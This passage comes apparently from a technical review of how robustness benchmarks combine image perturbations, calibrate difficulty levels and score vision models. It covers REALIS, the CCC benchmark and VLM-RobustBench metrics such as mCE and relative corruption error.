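The competition used 36 types of perturbation across its stages, including Gaussian blur, white noise, compression by neural networks, invisible watermarks and attacks that erase watermarks. Each stage had a different set of types so that teams couldn't tune their detectors to a fixed list, and the last stages were more complicated. The organisers ran their own detectors on degraded images to find the most challenging types, so the selection may partly reflect the weaknesses of those detectors.

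One of the sets, "Validation Hard", leaves out the ordinary validation set's motion blur, pixelation and brightness changes and adds neural compression, repeated compression and a watermark attack. It also adds new image generators, including Nano Banana and Seedream 4. If a detector scores lower on it, the distortions or the generators could be the reason.

Many of the same researchers built a larger test with a more fully specified pipeline. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, describe a dataset of 1.43 million real and generated images. The pipeline has 35 transformations in eleven groups:

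- blur
- colour distortion
- conventional compression
- neural compression
- repeated and mixed compression
- noise
- brightness changes
- geometric transforms
- spatial distortions
- invisible watermarks
- adversarial attacks

For each image, the program draws 1 to 5 of the eleven groups without replacement, picks one transformation from each and applies them in random order. Each transformation has five strength levels, from barely perceptible to severe, but the image should remain recognisable. The program draws the level from a discretised Gaussian (a bell curve cut into five steps), so moderate strengths are much more common than extreme ones. For instance, a curve centred on level 3 with a standard deviation of one level would give the five levels probabilities of 5.4%, 24.4%, 40.3%, 24.4% and 5.4%.

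The program saves the exact chain of distortions and their strengths for every image. Each distorted image also has a clean version, so researchers can see which detectors keep their performance. Of two detectors trained on REALIS, UFD did worse than DMID on clean images from the hardest part of the dataset. After processing, UFD kept an AUC of about 0.76, while DMID fell to 0.63.

The saved chains also let researchers break down results by transformation. Gushchin and colleagues list mixed recompression, glass blur and shot noise among the transformations with the largest losses in REALIS, but they warn that the comparisons describe complete processing chains, not the causal effect of one stage. If an image is equally likely to have 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 distortions, an image with a noise distortion has 2.67 others on average, and only one such image in 15 has noise alone. Comparing noisy images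 with their clean partners therefore also measures the effects of the other distortions.

A better comparison, using the same data, is between images with and without a noise distortion. Under the same assumption, images without noise have 2.75 distortions on average, nearly the same as the 2.67 that accompany noise in the other images. The difference in score between the two sets is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much noise adds to the damage from other distortions, but it doesn't give the effect of noise on a clean image.

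### How many combinations a test can cover

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of types. With 42 types, an image can receive any of 42 first and any of the remaining 41 second, which gives

42 × 41 = 1,722 ordered pairs

If each member of the pair can have any of three levels, there are

1,722 × 3 × 3 = 15,498 settings

If each of 600 photographs received one random pair, at least 1,122 of the ordered pairs would have no images. Even if the designer ignored levels, hardly any pair would have more than two or three. Collecting 100 images for every setting would require about 1.55 million in total, and applying every setting to all 600 photographs would produce 9.3 million.

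A few hundred images are enough to estimate an average over the whole mixture. They also give a rough estimate for each type, since each type appears in about 29 images when every photograph gets two perturbations. To learn about particular pairs, the designer has to choose a few in advance. Four types make 12 ordered pairs, and applying each pair to all 600 photographs takes 7,200 images, less than a tenth of what the single-type test needs.

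The same limits apply to the published tests. The public test set of the NTIRE competition has 2,500 images and 22 distortion types. Half of the images are distorted copies, and if the five possible numbers of distortions are equally likely, about 250 images have exactly two. The 22 types form 462 ordered pairs, so there is roughly one image for every two pairs. The rule against choosing two types from one group removes some pairs, but not enough to change the conclusion.

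REALIS has 100,000 images in its main test set. On the same assumption, any two of its eleven groups occur together in about 7,300 images, which is plenty for a result on a pair such as blur and compression. But only about 20,000 images have five distortions, and five groups chosen from eleven can be applied in 55,440 sequences. Most of these sequences therefore never occur, even without counting the transformations within each group and their strengths.

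### What a pooled score can hide

The average accuracy drop can rise steadily from easy to hard while the drop from one perturbation falls. This happens with the InternVL3.5 models in VLM-RobustBench on four of the perturbations discussed earlier: motion blur, upsampling, pixelation and glass blur. Averaged over the four, the models' accuracy drops on MMBench are 3.7 points at the low level, 7.6 at the middle level and 14.5 at the high level. A pooled test with equal numbers of each type would estimate these averages, so its levels would look well ordered even though the drop from glass blur shrinks as the level rises.

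The middle average also combines a 17.6-point drop for upsampling with a 1.6-point drop for pixelation. Another model could lose 7.6 points on each of the four types and have the same pooled score. Someone whose cameras produce low-resolution images would have good reason to prefer the second model.

Some researchers check for this by showing individual types next to the average. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), a test of a model for medical images, reports mean rank and also plots performance against severity for noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes, JPEG compression and blocked-out regions. The plots suggest that the model's good average doesn't come from a single type, but they are selected examples, so a full table of types and levels would be stronger evidence.

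Pooling may also hide errors in a model's confidence. A classifier is calibrated if it gets 70% of the answers right among images to which it assigns 70% confidence. Those images can still include one group with 60% correct answers and another with 80%. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, estimate this hidden variation, called grouping loss. For squared error it is

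GL = E[ Var( *Q* | *S* ) ]

where *S* is the model's confidence and *Q* is the true probability that its answer is correct for a given image.

One study made a merged version of ImageNet-C by applying one of 19 perturbations, chosen at random, to each of the 50,000 validation images. It compared this with a version that had snow on every image, both at severity 5. To estimate grouping loss, which is the variation in accuracy among images with similar confidence, the study divided such images into regions using the networks' internal features and compared the share of correct answers in each region. The networks showed more grouping loss on the snow images than on the merged ones.

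Perez-Lebel and colleagues offer an intuition for this result: the differences that one perturbation creates may cancel those of another. An invented example shows how. Suppose a model gives all of these images 70% confidence, and each cell has the same number of images:

| Perturbation | Correct on animals | Correct on vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60% | 80% |
| Blur | 80% | 60% |
| Both pooled | 70% | 70% |

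The pooled row looks perfectly calibrated for animals and vehicles alike. In snow, however, the model is overconfident about animals and underconfident about vehicles.

The experiment doesn't establish that this happened, because snow is only one of the 19 types and its grouping loss may be higher than most. Running the other 18 separately would show whether the merged set's grouping loss is lower than the average across the 19 types.

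The true grouping loss of a merged set can't fall below that average, at least if the type of damage is recognisable from the image. The variance of *Q* in the merged set equals the average variance within each type plus the variance between types, which is never negative. Any cancellation must therefore come from the way the estimate averages over regions that contain several types. A designer who has saved each image's type can recover the hidden differences by also dividing the regions by type.

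### Separating strength from number

*A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (2025) includes a diagram of ImageNet-C that shows the clean image, the type of corruption and its severity as separate causes of a distorted image. Stacking perturbations adds two more causes, their number and their order. To find the effect of one cause, a designer has to change it while holding the others constant.

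Many three-level recipes do this. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses severities 1, 3 and 5 of a five-level scale as its mild, moderate and severe levels, so only the strength changes. But Azizmalayeri and Rohban's low, moderate and high levels mean something different from one method to the next. The last column below gives their measure of how well a classifier's confidence separates altered CIFAR-10 images from the originals, from 0.5 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

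| Method | What changes | Low, moderate, high | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | strength | standard deviation 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.57, 0.79, 0.96 |
| Cutout (blanked squares) | number | 1, 2, 4 squares | 0.57, 0.63, 0.72 |
| RandAugment (random operations in sequence) | number and strength | 2 at 0.125, 4 at 0.25, 8 at 0.5 | 0.62, 0.77, 0.94 |
| AutoAugment (learned sets of operations) | source of the set | SVHN, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | 0.78, 0.66, 0.74 |

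RandAugment doubles both the number of operations and their strength at each step, so we can't tell from its three figures whether number or strength separates the images. AutoAugment's levels aren't ordered by either one, and its "low" set changes CIFAR-10 images the most by this measure.

Ant International, one of the teams in the NTIRE competition, also changed both the number of distortions and their severity when preparing its training images. Gushchin and colleagues report that its mild images have 1 to 3 distortions, its moderate images 3 to 6, and its heavy images always 6. The mean of the severity distribution rises from 0 to 2.5 and then 3.5. Changing both is reasonable for training, where the aim is variety, but in a test it would be unclear whether a low score on the heavy set came from the number of distortions or their severity.

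REALIS draws each distortion's strength independently, so the average strength is the same for short and long chains, but longer chains are more likely to include a strong distortion. With the bell curve described above, 30% of images with one distortion would have it at level 4 or 5, while 83% of images with five distortions would have at least one at those levels. If longer chains cause more errors, a single strong distortion may be responsible.

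A small factorial design, which tests every combination of two factors, separates number from strength. Here the factors are one or three perturbations, and mild or strong intensity:

1. For each photograph, draw three types and an order from its seed.
2. Choose one of the three for the single-perturbation images. Rotate the choice between first, second and third place so that all types are equally represented.
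3. Make four copies: the single perturbation at mild strength, the same one at strong strength, all three at mild strength, and all three at strong strength.
4. Run the model on the clean photograph and the four copies.

With 600 photographs, this takes 3,000 model runs. Invented accuracy drops for two models show why the two extra sets are worth the cost:

| Set | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
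| One mild | 2 | 2 |
| One strong | 30 | 6 |
| Three mild | 7 | 31 |
| Three strong | 35 | 35 |

A test with only an easy set (one mild perturbation) and a hard set (three strong ones) would give both models the same results, a drop of 2 points on the easy set and 35 on the hard set. Model A fails on the hard set because the perturbations are strong, and model B because there are several of them. A team improving model A should therefore work on strong perturbations, while a team improving model B should work on combinations of mild ones.

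Write *D*(*n*, *s*) for the drop with *n* perturbations at strength *s*. The difference between the easy and hard sets then has three parts:

- strength: *D*(1, strong) − *D*(1, mild)
- number: *D*(3, mild) − *D*(1, mild)
- interaction: *D*(3, strong) − *D*(1, strong) − *D*(3, mild) + *D*(1, mild)

For model A, these are 28, 5 and 0 points, and for model B they are 4, 29 and 0. The figures depend on which intensities the designer chose as mild and strong, so a different pair could change their relative sizes. A nonzero interaction would mean that the effect of strength depends on how many perturbations the image has.

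## What happens when perturbations are combined

Adding easy noise to an image with easy blur doesn't necessarily produce an easy image. Each level describes the effect of one perturbation on a clean photograph, but when two are combined, the second alters an image that the first has already changed. It may remove some of the earlier damage or make it worse, and the result can depend on the order. The difficulty also depends on the model, which may handle blur and noise separately but fail on images that have both.

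### Noise and blur in either order

Noise followed by blur gives a different image from blur followed by noise, and the size of the difference is easy to calculate. Let *x* be the image and *n* the noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel and has standard deviation *s*. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, so

blur(*x* + *n*) = blur(*x*) + blur(*n*)

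In the opposite order, the result is blur(*x*) + *n*. The picture itself is equally blurred either way. Only the noise differs.

If the weights are *w*<sub>*i*</sub>, the averaged noise has variance *s*² Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>². In a Gaussian blur of width *b* pixels (the standard deviation of the bell curve), a pixel at distance *r* has weight

*w*(*r*) = e<sup>−*r*²/(2*b*²)</sup> / (2π*b*²)

Replacing the sum of the squared weights with an integral over the plane gives 1/(4π*b*²). The noise that remains therefore has a standard deviation of about

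*s*′ = *s* / (2*b*√π)

At *b* = 1.5, this divides the noise by 5.3, so 0.10 becomes 0.019. The table compares the formula with an exact sum over the pixel grid, using the three blur radii from VLM-RobustBench as widths and its high noise setting of 0.10:

| Blur width (pixels) | Noise then blur, formula | Noise then blur, exact sum | Blur then noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.064 | 0.10 |
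| 1.5 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.10 |

A designer could label both orders "high noise, mid blur", even though one leaves five times as much noise as the other. The weaker noise is slightly below the benchmark's low setting of 0.02.

The formula becomes inaccurate when the blur width is much below one pixel. At half a pixel, nearly all the weight falls on a few pixels, so the integral approximates the sum poorly. The formula also assumes no clipping, which happens when noise pushes a pixel beyond black or white and the program resets it to that limit. In a black area, clipping removes the negative half of the noise. With *s* = 0.10, this raises the average brightness to 0.04, and blurring can't remove the resulting grey tint.

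The model's preprocessing can reduce the difference between the two orders. Blurred noise comes in soft blotches several pixels wide, which survive resizing better than fine specks. The fourfold shrinking described earlier lowers the fine noise from 0.10 to 0.025, but the blotchy noise only from 0.019 to about 0.015. The difference between them falls from fivefold in the file to less than twofold at the network's input.

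### Masking and amplification

In the example above, blur masks some of the noise's effect. Other perturbations can do this too. A solid square hides any noise on the object underneath. Strong JPEG compression discards fine variation in brightness, including some weak noise. Blurring a pixelated image softens the edges of the blocks but can't restore the detail inside them.

Darkening an image before adding noise makes the noise stronger relative to the picture. Suppose a program multiplies the brightness by 0.3 and then adds noise of 0.10. The contrast between an object and its background falls to 0.3 times its original value, while the noise keeps its full strength. Relative to the picture, this is the same as noise of 0.33 at the original brightness. If the program adds the noise first, darkening reduces the contrast and the noise by the same factor, and the noise stays at 0.10 relative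 to the picture.

The right order of perturbations depends on what the test is supposed to imitate. In a camera, the lens and any movement blur the light before the sensor adds noise, and compression comes last, so a test that imitates a camera should use that order. Reposted images have no fixed order of edits, so a random order makes more sense for them.

### What counts as an interaction

Two perturbations interact if their joint effect differs from what their separate effects predict. The rule used to make this prediction is called a baseline, and different baselines can give different answers about whether the perturbations interact.

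Suppose a model keeps 90% of its correct answers under perturbation *A* and 80% under *B*. If the failures are independent, *B* breaks the same share of the answers that survive *A* as it does of all answers, and the model keeps

0.90 × 0.80 = 72%

Adding the losses instead gives 100 − 10 − 20 = 70%. The two points between them are the answers that both perturbations would break, which addition counts twice. With *R* for the share of correct answers kept, the interaction relative to independence is

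*I* = *R*<sub>*AB*</sub> − *R*<sub>*A*</sub> × *R*<sub>*B*</sub>

A negative value means that the perturbations do more damage together than predicted, and a positive value means that they do less.

Guessing complicates both predictions. On a question with four options, a model that can see nothing still scores 25%. Suppose that it knows every answer on clean images, and that under perturbation it either still knows the answer or guesses at random. Accuracy *a* then corresponds to a known share of

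*k* = (*a* − 0.25) / 0.75

Independence should apply to the known shares, because a lucky guess under *A* tells us nothing about whether the model can still read the image. The correction hardly matters for mild perturbations, but it matters a lot for strong ones:

| Baseline | Accuracy of 90% and 80% alone | Accuracy of 50% and 40% alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the losses | 70% | −10% |
| Independence | 72% | 20% |
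| Independence, corrected for guessing | 72.7% | 30% |

Correcting for guessing leaves the additive prediction at 70% in the mild case. In the strong case, the additive prediction is impossible, and the lowest score to expect is 25%. If the model scores 25% on the strong pair, it beats the 20% predicted by uncorrected independence, which suggests that the perturbations partly mask each other. But the same score is below the corrected prediction of 30%, which suggests that they amplify each other.

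Independence can also fail because some photographs are harder than others. Suppose a model answers 500 questions correctly on clean images. *A* breaks 50 of these answers and *B* breaks 100, but 30 of the broken answers are to the same questions, perhaps because the objects are small. The model therefore answers 380 questions (76%) correctly under each perturbation separately. If it answers 360 correctly when both perturbations are present, the result matches the 72% expected under independence (90% × 80%). Yet at least 20 questions that survived each perturbation separately have failed under the pair. The three accuracy figures don't reveal these cases, but a designer can find them by saving the model's answer to every question.

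### An experiment with up to six corruptions

In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on single corruptions and tested them on combinations. The six corruptions were lower contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation and a swirl. Each training image was either clean or had one corruption. The 160 test combinations were all 30 ordered pairs, 40 sequences of three corruptions, and 30 sequences each of four, five and six. The experiment covered handwritten characters from 47 classes, ordinary objects from 10 classes and the faces of 388 people.

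On single corruptions, the classifiers came close to the accuracy of a model trained and tested on clean images. They scored far above chance on pairs and fairly well on sequences of three. With five or six corruptions, models trained with the two ordinary methods rarely did better than chance. If the corruptions acted independently, accuracy would fall much less. Even if each of six corruptions broke 5% of the correct answers, the model would still keep 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 74%, of them.

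Lost information explains some of this, since every extra corruption makes the picture harder to recognize. But inverting the colours and rotating the image by 90 degrees loses no information, because a program could reverse both exactly. Neither ordinary training method reached the clean ceiling on any pair, even those made only of reversible corruptions, so for at least those pairs the classifiers failed to use information that was still in the image.

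Mason and colleagues also built a network with a separate module for each corruption, trained to undo that corruption's effect inside the network. For a combination, they switched on the relevant modules in turn. This network had higher average accuracy than the others in almost every comparison, which is further evidence that part of the loss comes from the model. Someone has to tell the network which corruptions are present, so it isn't a practical solution. Its results also varied considerably between training runs, and in one run they were much worse on faces.

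The gap between single corruptions and combinations is probably larger here than in an ordinary perturbation test, because these models had trained on each corruption alone but on none of the combinations. A model that had trained on neither would do worse on single corruptions, so its score would have less room to fall on combinations. Some of the corruptions, such as swirls and inverted colours, are also less like everyday image damage than blur or compression.

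### Continuously Changing Corruptions

A designer can measure the difficulty of a pair of perturbations directly instead of predicting it from the difficulty of each one. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) did this on a large scale for the Continuously Changing Corruptions benchmark (CCC). An earlier workshop version, *CCC*, had already applied two corruptions at a time with controlled difficulty.

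The benchmark tests methods that keep updating a classifier on unlabeled incoming images while it is in use. Some of these methods work well at first but later become worse than the original classifier. Previous researchers had looked for this decline by joining ImageNet-C's 15 types of damage, at severity 5, into one long stream. Some types are much harder than others, so a fall in accuracy could mean either that the method was failing or that the images had become harder. Press and colleagues wanted the type of damage to change gradually while the difficulty stayed the same.

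They calibrated the pairs and built the stream as follows:

1. Take two ImageNet-C types and an order. Extend the five severities to a finer scale from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, which gives 21 settings for each type and 441 combinations.
2. Apply each combination to the same 5,000 ImageNet validation images, run a pretrained ResNet-50 on them and record its accuracy.
3. Repeat this for the other pairs. The total was more than 463 million corrupted images, which matches 210 ordered pairs × 441 combinations × 5,000 images. Each pair therefore seems to have been measured in both orders.
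4. Set a target accuracy for the ResNet-50: 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard.
5. Find a path through the 441 combinations that starts with the first type alone and ends with the second alone. Each step either lowers the first severity by 0.25 or raises the second by 0.25. Choose the path whose average accuracy is closest to the target.
6. Draw 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images for each step, crop and flip them at random, and apply the two corruptions. At the end of the path, continue from the second type to a third, until the stream has 7.5 million images.

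Three transition speeds and three random orderings give nine streams per level. On the finished streams, the ResNet-50 scored 34.1%, 17.3% and 1.5%, close to the targets. The public code for *RDumb* uses settings of 40, 20 and 0 for the same three levels. Random cropping may be one reason for the difference, since it isn't part of the calibration described in the paper.

Even CCC-Easy is severe compared with most other benchmarks. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured 76.1% accuracy for a ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet images, and its accuracy on CCC-Easy is about 42 points lower. On CCC-Hard, its accuracy is close to zero.

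The path lengths show that severity is a poor measure of difficulty. Each step changes one severity by 0.25, so a path's length gives the sum of the first type's starting severity and the second type's final severity. In CCC-Easy, the shortest path has 11 points and the longest 36, which correspond to sums of 2.5 and 8.75. Some pairs of types therefore need more than three times the total severity of others to bring the ResNet-50 to roughly the same average accuracy. Because the method matches only the average along a path, individual steps can be easier or harder than the target.

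Keeping the difficulty steadier revealed failures that had not appeared on the older stream. A method called ETA scored 43.8% on the older stream, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted network. On CCC-Medium, ETA scored only 1.1%, compared with 17.3% for the unadapted network. Press and colleagues' method, which resets the network to its original state every 1,000 updates, scored 38.9% there. Later adaptation research has continued to use the benchmark.

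Anyone with the full calibration tables could also compute the interaction for all 210 ordered pairs and compare the two orders, though the paper didn't set out to study this. For each pair, the tables include the network's accuracy under the first type alone, the second alone and both together. Guessing would hardly affect the result, because chance accuracy among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is 0.1%.

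### Difficulty for other models

The ResNet-50 sets the levels in CCC, so the levels describe difficulty for the ResNet-50. Press and colleagues also report how other classifiers performed on the medium and hard streams without adaptation:

| Model | CCC-Medium (%) | CCC-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12.2 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50, the reference model | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix training | 27.9 | 5.6 |
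| Swin-T | 33.2 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment training | 38.9 | 24.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 42.0 | 22.0 |
| MaxViT-T | 45.1 | 22.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 with AugMix and DeepAugment training | 47.8 | 15.6 |

AugMix and DeepAugment are training methods that alter images to make a network more robust. Swin-T, ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-T are vision transformers, which use a different architecture from the ResNets.

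ViT-B/16 is more accurate on CCC-Hard than the reference model, a ResNet-50, is on CCC-Medium, so CCC-Hard is nearly impossible for the ResNet-50 but only moderately hard for ViT-B/16. The drop from medium to hard also differs, with ViT-B/16 keeping about half its accuracy and the ResNet-50 less than a tenth.

The ranking may also change between levels. Without adaptation, ResNeXt-101 is first on CCC-Medium but fourth on CCC-Hard, behind a ResNet-50 with the same kind of training. However, the two models' unadapted CCC-Hard entries could have been swapped in the paper's table, since ResNeXt-101 is ahead of that ResNet-50 at both levels with either of two adaptation methods.

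None of these averages shows whether the pairs within a level are equally hard for another model. Suppose two pairs each leave the ResNet-50 with 17% accuracy, but one leaves a second model with 60% and the other leaves it with 24%. The second model would average 42%, the same as ViT-B/16 on CCC-Medium, but its accuracy would swing by 36 points as the stream moved between the pairs. Press and colleagues report that the accuracy of unadapted vision transformers is stable on CCC. This is evidence against large swings over long stretches, but it doesn't rule out differences between individual pairs, which can cancel out in an average over many images.

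A very low target makes this problem worse. Once the ResNet-50 gets almost everything wrong, adding more damage barely changes its score. A pair that is just hard enough and one that is far harder then get nearly the same score, even though a stronger model could score quite differently on them. The reference model therefore needs to be accurate enough that its score can still fall at the hardest level. Hendrycks and Dietterich had used AlexNet to normalise scores, but Press and colleagues considered it less relevant to present-day work. The same objection now applies to the ResNet-50, especially for someone testing vision-language models.

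Longer mixtures can also affect models differently. Gushchin and colleagues found this with REALIS-trained detectors of AI-generated images. Processing the images in the ordinary test set lowered the ROC AUC of one detector, DIRE, from 0.973 to 0.779, but raised that of another, AIDE, from 0.601 to 0.640. AIDE was already a weak detector, so its gain is little evidence of robustness, but no single difficulty label fits the processed images for both detectors.

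A designer can check for such differences before publishing the levels. For example, they could choose 20 mixtures on which the reference model has the same accuracy, test a second model of a different type on them, and report its highest and lowest scores. A narrow range would support using one label for all 20, but if the range is wide, the label should name the reference model.

### Calibrating larger mixtures

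Measuring every combination quickly becomes impractical. Applying three of 15 corruption types to each image gives 2,730 ordered triples, and each triple has 21³ = 9,261 combinations of severity. At 5,000 images per combination, the CCC procedure would need about 126 billion corrupted images.

A designer who needs only three levels can calibrate a few fixed recipes instead. For example, a recipe might apply blur, then noise, then compression, with a single parameter that sets their strengths from 0 (no change) to 1 (all three at maximum). The designer measures the reference model's accuracy at ten values of the parameter, then interpolates to find the values that give the target accuracy drops, just as for a single perturbation. With 5,000 images, this takes 50,000 model runs per recipe. The measurements already include any masking or amplification. The calibration applies only to that recipe,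 so reversing blur and noise would require a new one.

Another option is to predict difficulty from all the settings together. *Predicting the Reliability of an Image Classifier under Image Distortion* (2024) treats the settings of several distortions, such as rotation and brightness, as a single point. A classifier is reliable at that point if its accuracy on the distorted images reaches a chosen threshold. The aim is to train a second classifier to predict from the settings alone whether the first will be reliable. Using two thresholds instead of one would divide the combinations into easy, medium and hard, though a wrong prediction would put a combination in the wrong group.

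It would take even less work to measure how far the finished mixture differs from the original image and require the same distance for every mixture at a level. This would account for order effects such as blur removing noise, but equal distance doesn't ensure equal difficulty even for single perturbations. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) applied 18 single perturbations at four matched values of LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a neural network's features. They tested six vision-language models on 100 questions about images containing text. Averaged over the four values, the relative drop in accuracy from clean images was 2.0% for frost and 46.1% for pixelation. A fixed distance is therefore unlikely to make mixtures equally hard.

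## How results are scored and how precise they are

VLM-RobustBench produces 133 accuracy drops for each model on each dataset, and papers condense results like these into a few scores. These scores measure different things, so the same models can rank differently on each. The scores are also based on a limited number of questions, so a small difference may be due to chance.

### The main scores, worked out for one model

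InternVL3.5-4B, one of the smaller models in VLM-RobustBench, answered 86.3% of the MMBench questions correctly on clean images. Upsampling lowered its accuracy by 3.9 points at the low level, 17.6 at the middle level and 30.6 at the high level.

The simplest summary is the mean accuracy drop over all 133 settings, which is about 3.5 points for this model. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) uses such a mean as its benchmark score and describes the accuracy drop as the usual estimate of robustness in industry.

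The worst-case drop is the largest drop in any setting:

worst-case drop = max<sub>*A*,*s*</sub> accuracy drop (*A*, *s*)

For InternVL3.5-4B it is the 30.6 points from upsampling at the high level.

The severe-failure rate is the share of settings in which the model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. This model's clean accuracy is 86.3%, so the threshold is a loss of 8.63 points. It lost more than that in 13 of the 133 settings, a rate of 9.8%.

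Mean corruption error (mCE) compares the model's errors with those of a reference model. Write *E* for the error rate, which is 100% minus accuracy. The corruption error for perturbation *A* is

CE<sub>*A*</sub> = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *E*<sub>model</sub>(*A*, *s*) / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *E*<sub>reference</sub>(*A*, *s*)

and mCE is its average over all types. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided by AlexNet's errors because some types are much harder than others. Saxena and colleagues use the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each dataset, which is Gemma 3 on MMBench.

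On upsampled images, InternVL3.5-4B's error rates are 17.6%, 31.3% and 44.3%, which total 93.2. Gemma 3's are 17.2%, 29.9% and 46.8%, which total 93.9. The corruption error is therefore 93.2 / 93.9, or 99.3%. The average corruption error over all 49 types, counting each on/off transform as a type with one level, is 98.3%.

These sums include the questions that each model already got wrong on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative corruption error removes them by subtracting the clean error from every term, which leaves only the drops:

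(3.9 + 17.6 + 30.6) / (2.5 + 15.2 + 32.1) = 104.6%

InternVL3.5-4B makes slightly fewer errors than Gemma 3 on upsampled images, but only because it makes fewer before upsampling. Upsampling adds more errors for InternVL3.5-4B than for Gemma 3.

On MMBench, mCE mostly measures clean accuracy. Qwen3-VL-30B's clean error is 63.3% of that of Gemma 3, the reference model, and its mCE is 62.9%. For all eight other models, the two figures are within about seven points. Most perturbations in the test lower accuracy only slightly, so most of the errors included in mCE are ones the model also makes on clean images.

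### The no-image baseline

Without the images, InternVL3.5-4B still scored about 41.4% on MMBench, because general knowledge or a lucky guess is enough for some questions. Seeing the images therefore gained it 44.9 points. Saxena and colleagues call this difference the visual gain, and divide the accuracy drop by it to get the relative corruption error (RCE):

RCE = accuracy drop / (clean accuracy − accuracy without images) × 100%

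An RCE of 0% means the perturbation did no harm, and 100% means the model does no better than it would without the image. Upsampling at the high level gives InternVL3.5-4B an RCE of 30.6 / 44.9, or 68%, so it removes about two thirds of the benefit of seeing the image. Averaged over all settings, the model's RCE is 7.7%. Despite the name, this measure is different from Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative corruption error.

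The ratio is hard to interpret when the visual gain is small. A drop of 3 points is 7% of a 44.9-point gain but 42% of a 7.1-point gain. Qwen3-VL-4B had a visual gain of 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro, scoring 31.5% with images and 24.4% without. Elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the picture, lowered its score by 7.4 points at the high level, an RCE of 104%. The same setting lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's score by 13.9 points, almost twice as much, but its RCE is only 82% because its visual gain is 17.0 points.

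Saxena and colleagues call the 104% result, and a similar one for upsampling, "truly adversarial" because the damaged image appears to be worse than none. The evidence for this is a difference of one question. Their MMMU-Pro sample has 532 questions, but the scores seem to come from only 324 of them, because all nine published clean accuracies match whole numbers of questions out of 324, while five match no whole number out of 532. If so, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 102 questions correctly with clean images, 79 without images and 78 with distorted ones.

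The same model has a mean RCE of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, which would mean perturbations helped it. This corresponds to an average accuracy gain of about half a point, or fewer than two questions.

### Rankings under different scores

These are the MMBench results of the nine models in the main comparison. For every score except clean accuracy, lower is better.

| Model | Clean accuracy | mCE | Worst-case drop | Severe-failure rate | Mean RCE |
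|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 62.9 | 29.4 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 70.8 | 30.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 77.5 | 26.3 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 78.2 | 33.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 79.2 | 33.1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 81.2 | 31.6 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 92.0 | 29.4 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 98.3 | 30.6 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
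| Gemma 3 12B | 85.3 | 100.0 | 32.1 | 8.3 | 6.4 |

Molmo2-8B ranks third by mean RCE but last by worst-case drop. InternVL3.5-14B has one of the smallest worst-case drops but twice as many severe failures as Molmo2-8B. High-level upsampling causes the largest drop for all nine models, so the worst-case column compares them only on that setting and is of little use for software that never enlarges images.

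The changes are larger on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B ranks sixth by mCE and first by mean RCE, while Qwen3-VL-30B ranks second by mCE and seventh by mean RCE. The larger model answers more questions correctly at every level, but it gains more from the images, so its accuracy can fall further when they are perturbed.

Severe-failure rates aren't comparable between the two datasets because the threshold depends on clean accuracy. For Gemma 3, a setting counts as a severe failure if accuracy drops by more than 8.5 points on MMBench or more than 3.3 points on MMMU-Pro. This partly explains why the model's severe-failure rate is 8.3% on MMBench and 27.1% on MMMU-Pro.

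### How an average depends on the choice of types

The mean drop on MMBench at the high level, over nine models and 42 types, is about 4.6 points. Upsampling accounts for much of it, with an average drop of 30.7 points, and so does elastic distortion, with 25.3. Together they supply

(30.7 + 25.3) / (42 × 4.55) = 29%

of the total. Without them, the mean over the remaining 40 types is 3.4 points. Other figures in the paper agree with this calculation. The model-by-model lists of the most harmful perturbations give the same averages of 30.7 and 25.3. The mean RCE at the high level, 9.7% of an average visual gain of 46.7 points, gives a mean drop of 4.5.

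The low-level mean depends even more on two types. Glass blur lowers scores by about 8 points on average, and solarisation, which inverts the brightest tones, lowers them by about 5.6. The mean low-level drop over all 42 types is only 0.74 points, so these two supply some 44% of the total. Leaving them out would reduce the mean drop to about 0.43 and make the easy set look much easier, even with every other perturbation at the same intensity.

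Including several similar types can also give one kind of damage too much weight in the average. Ten of the 42 types change colour or tone and only three block out part of the picture, so colour and tone get more than three times the weight of occlusion. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) found this problem in ImageNet-C. A model's average there follows its robustness to blur more closely than its robustness to brightness changes, partly because the test has four kinds of blur. In that paper, two perturbations overlap if training on either one makes a model more robust to the other. A designer can reduce the imbalance by averaging within each family of similar types first and then across families, but still has to define the families.

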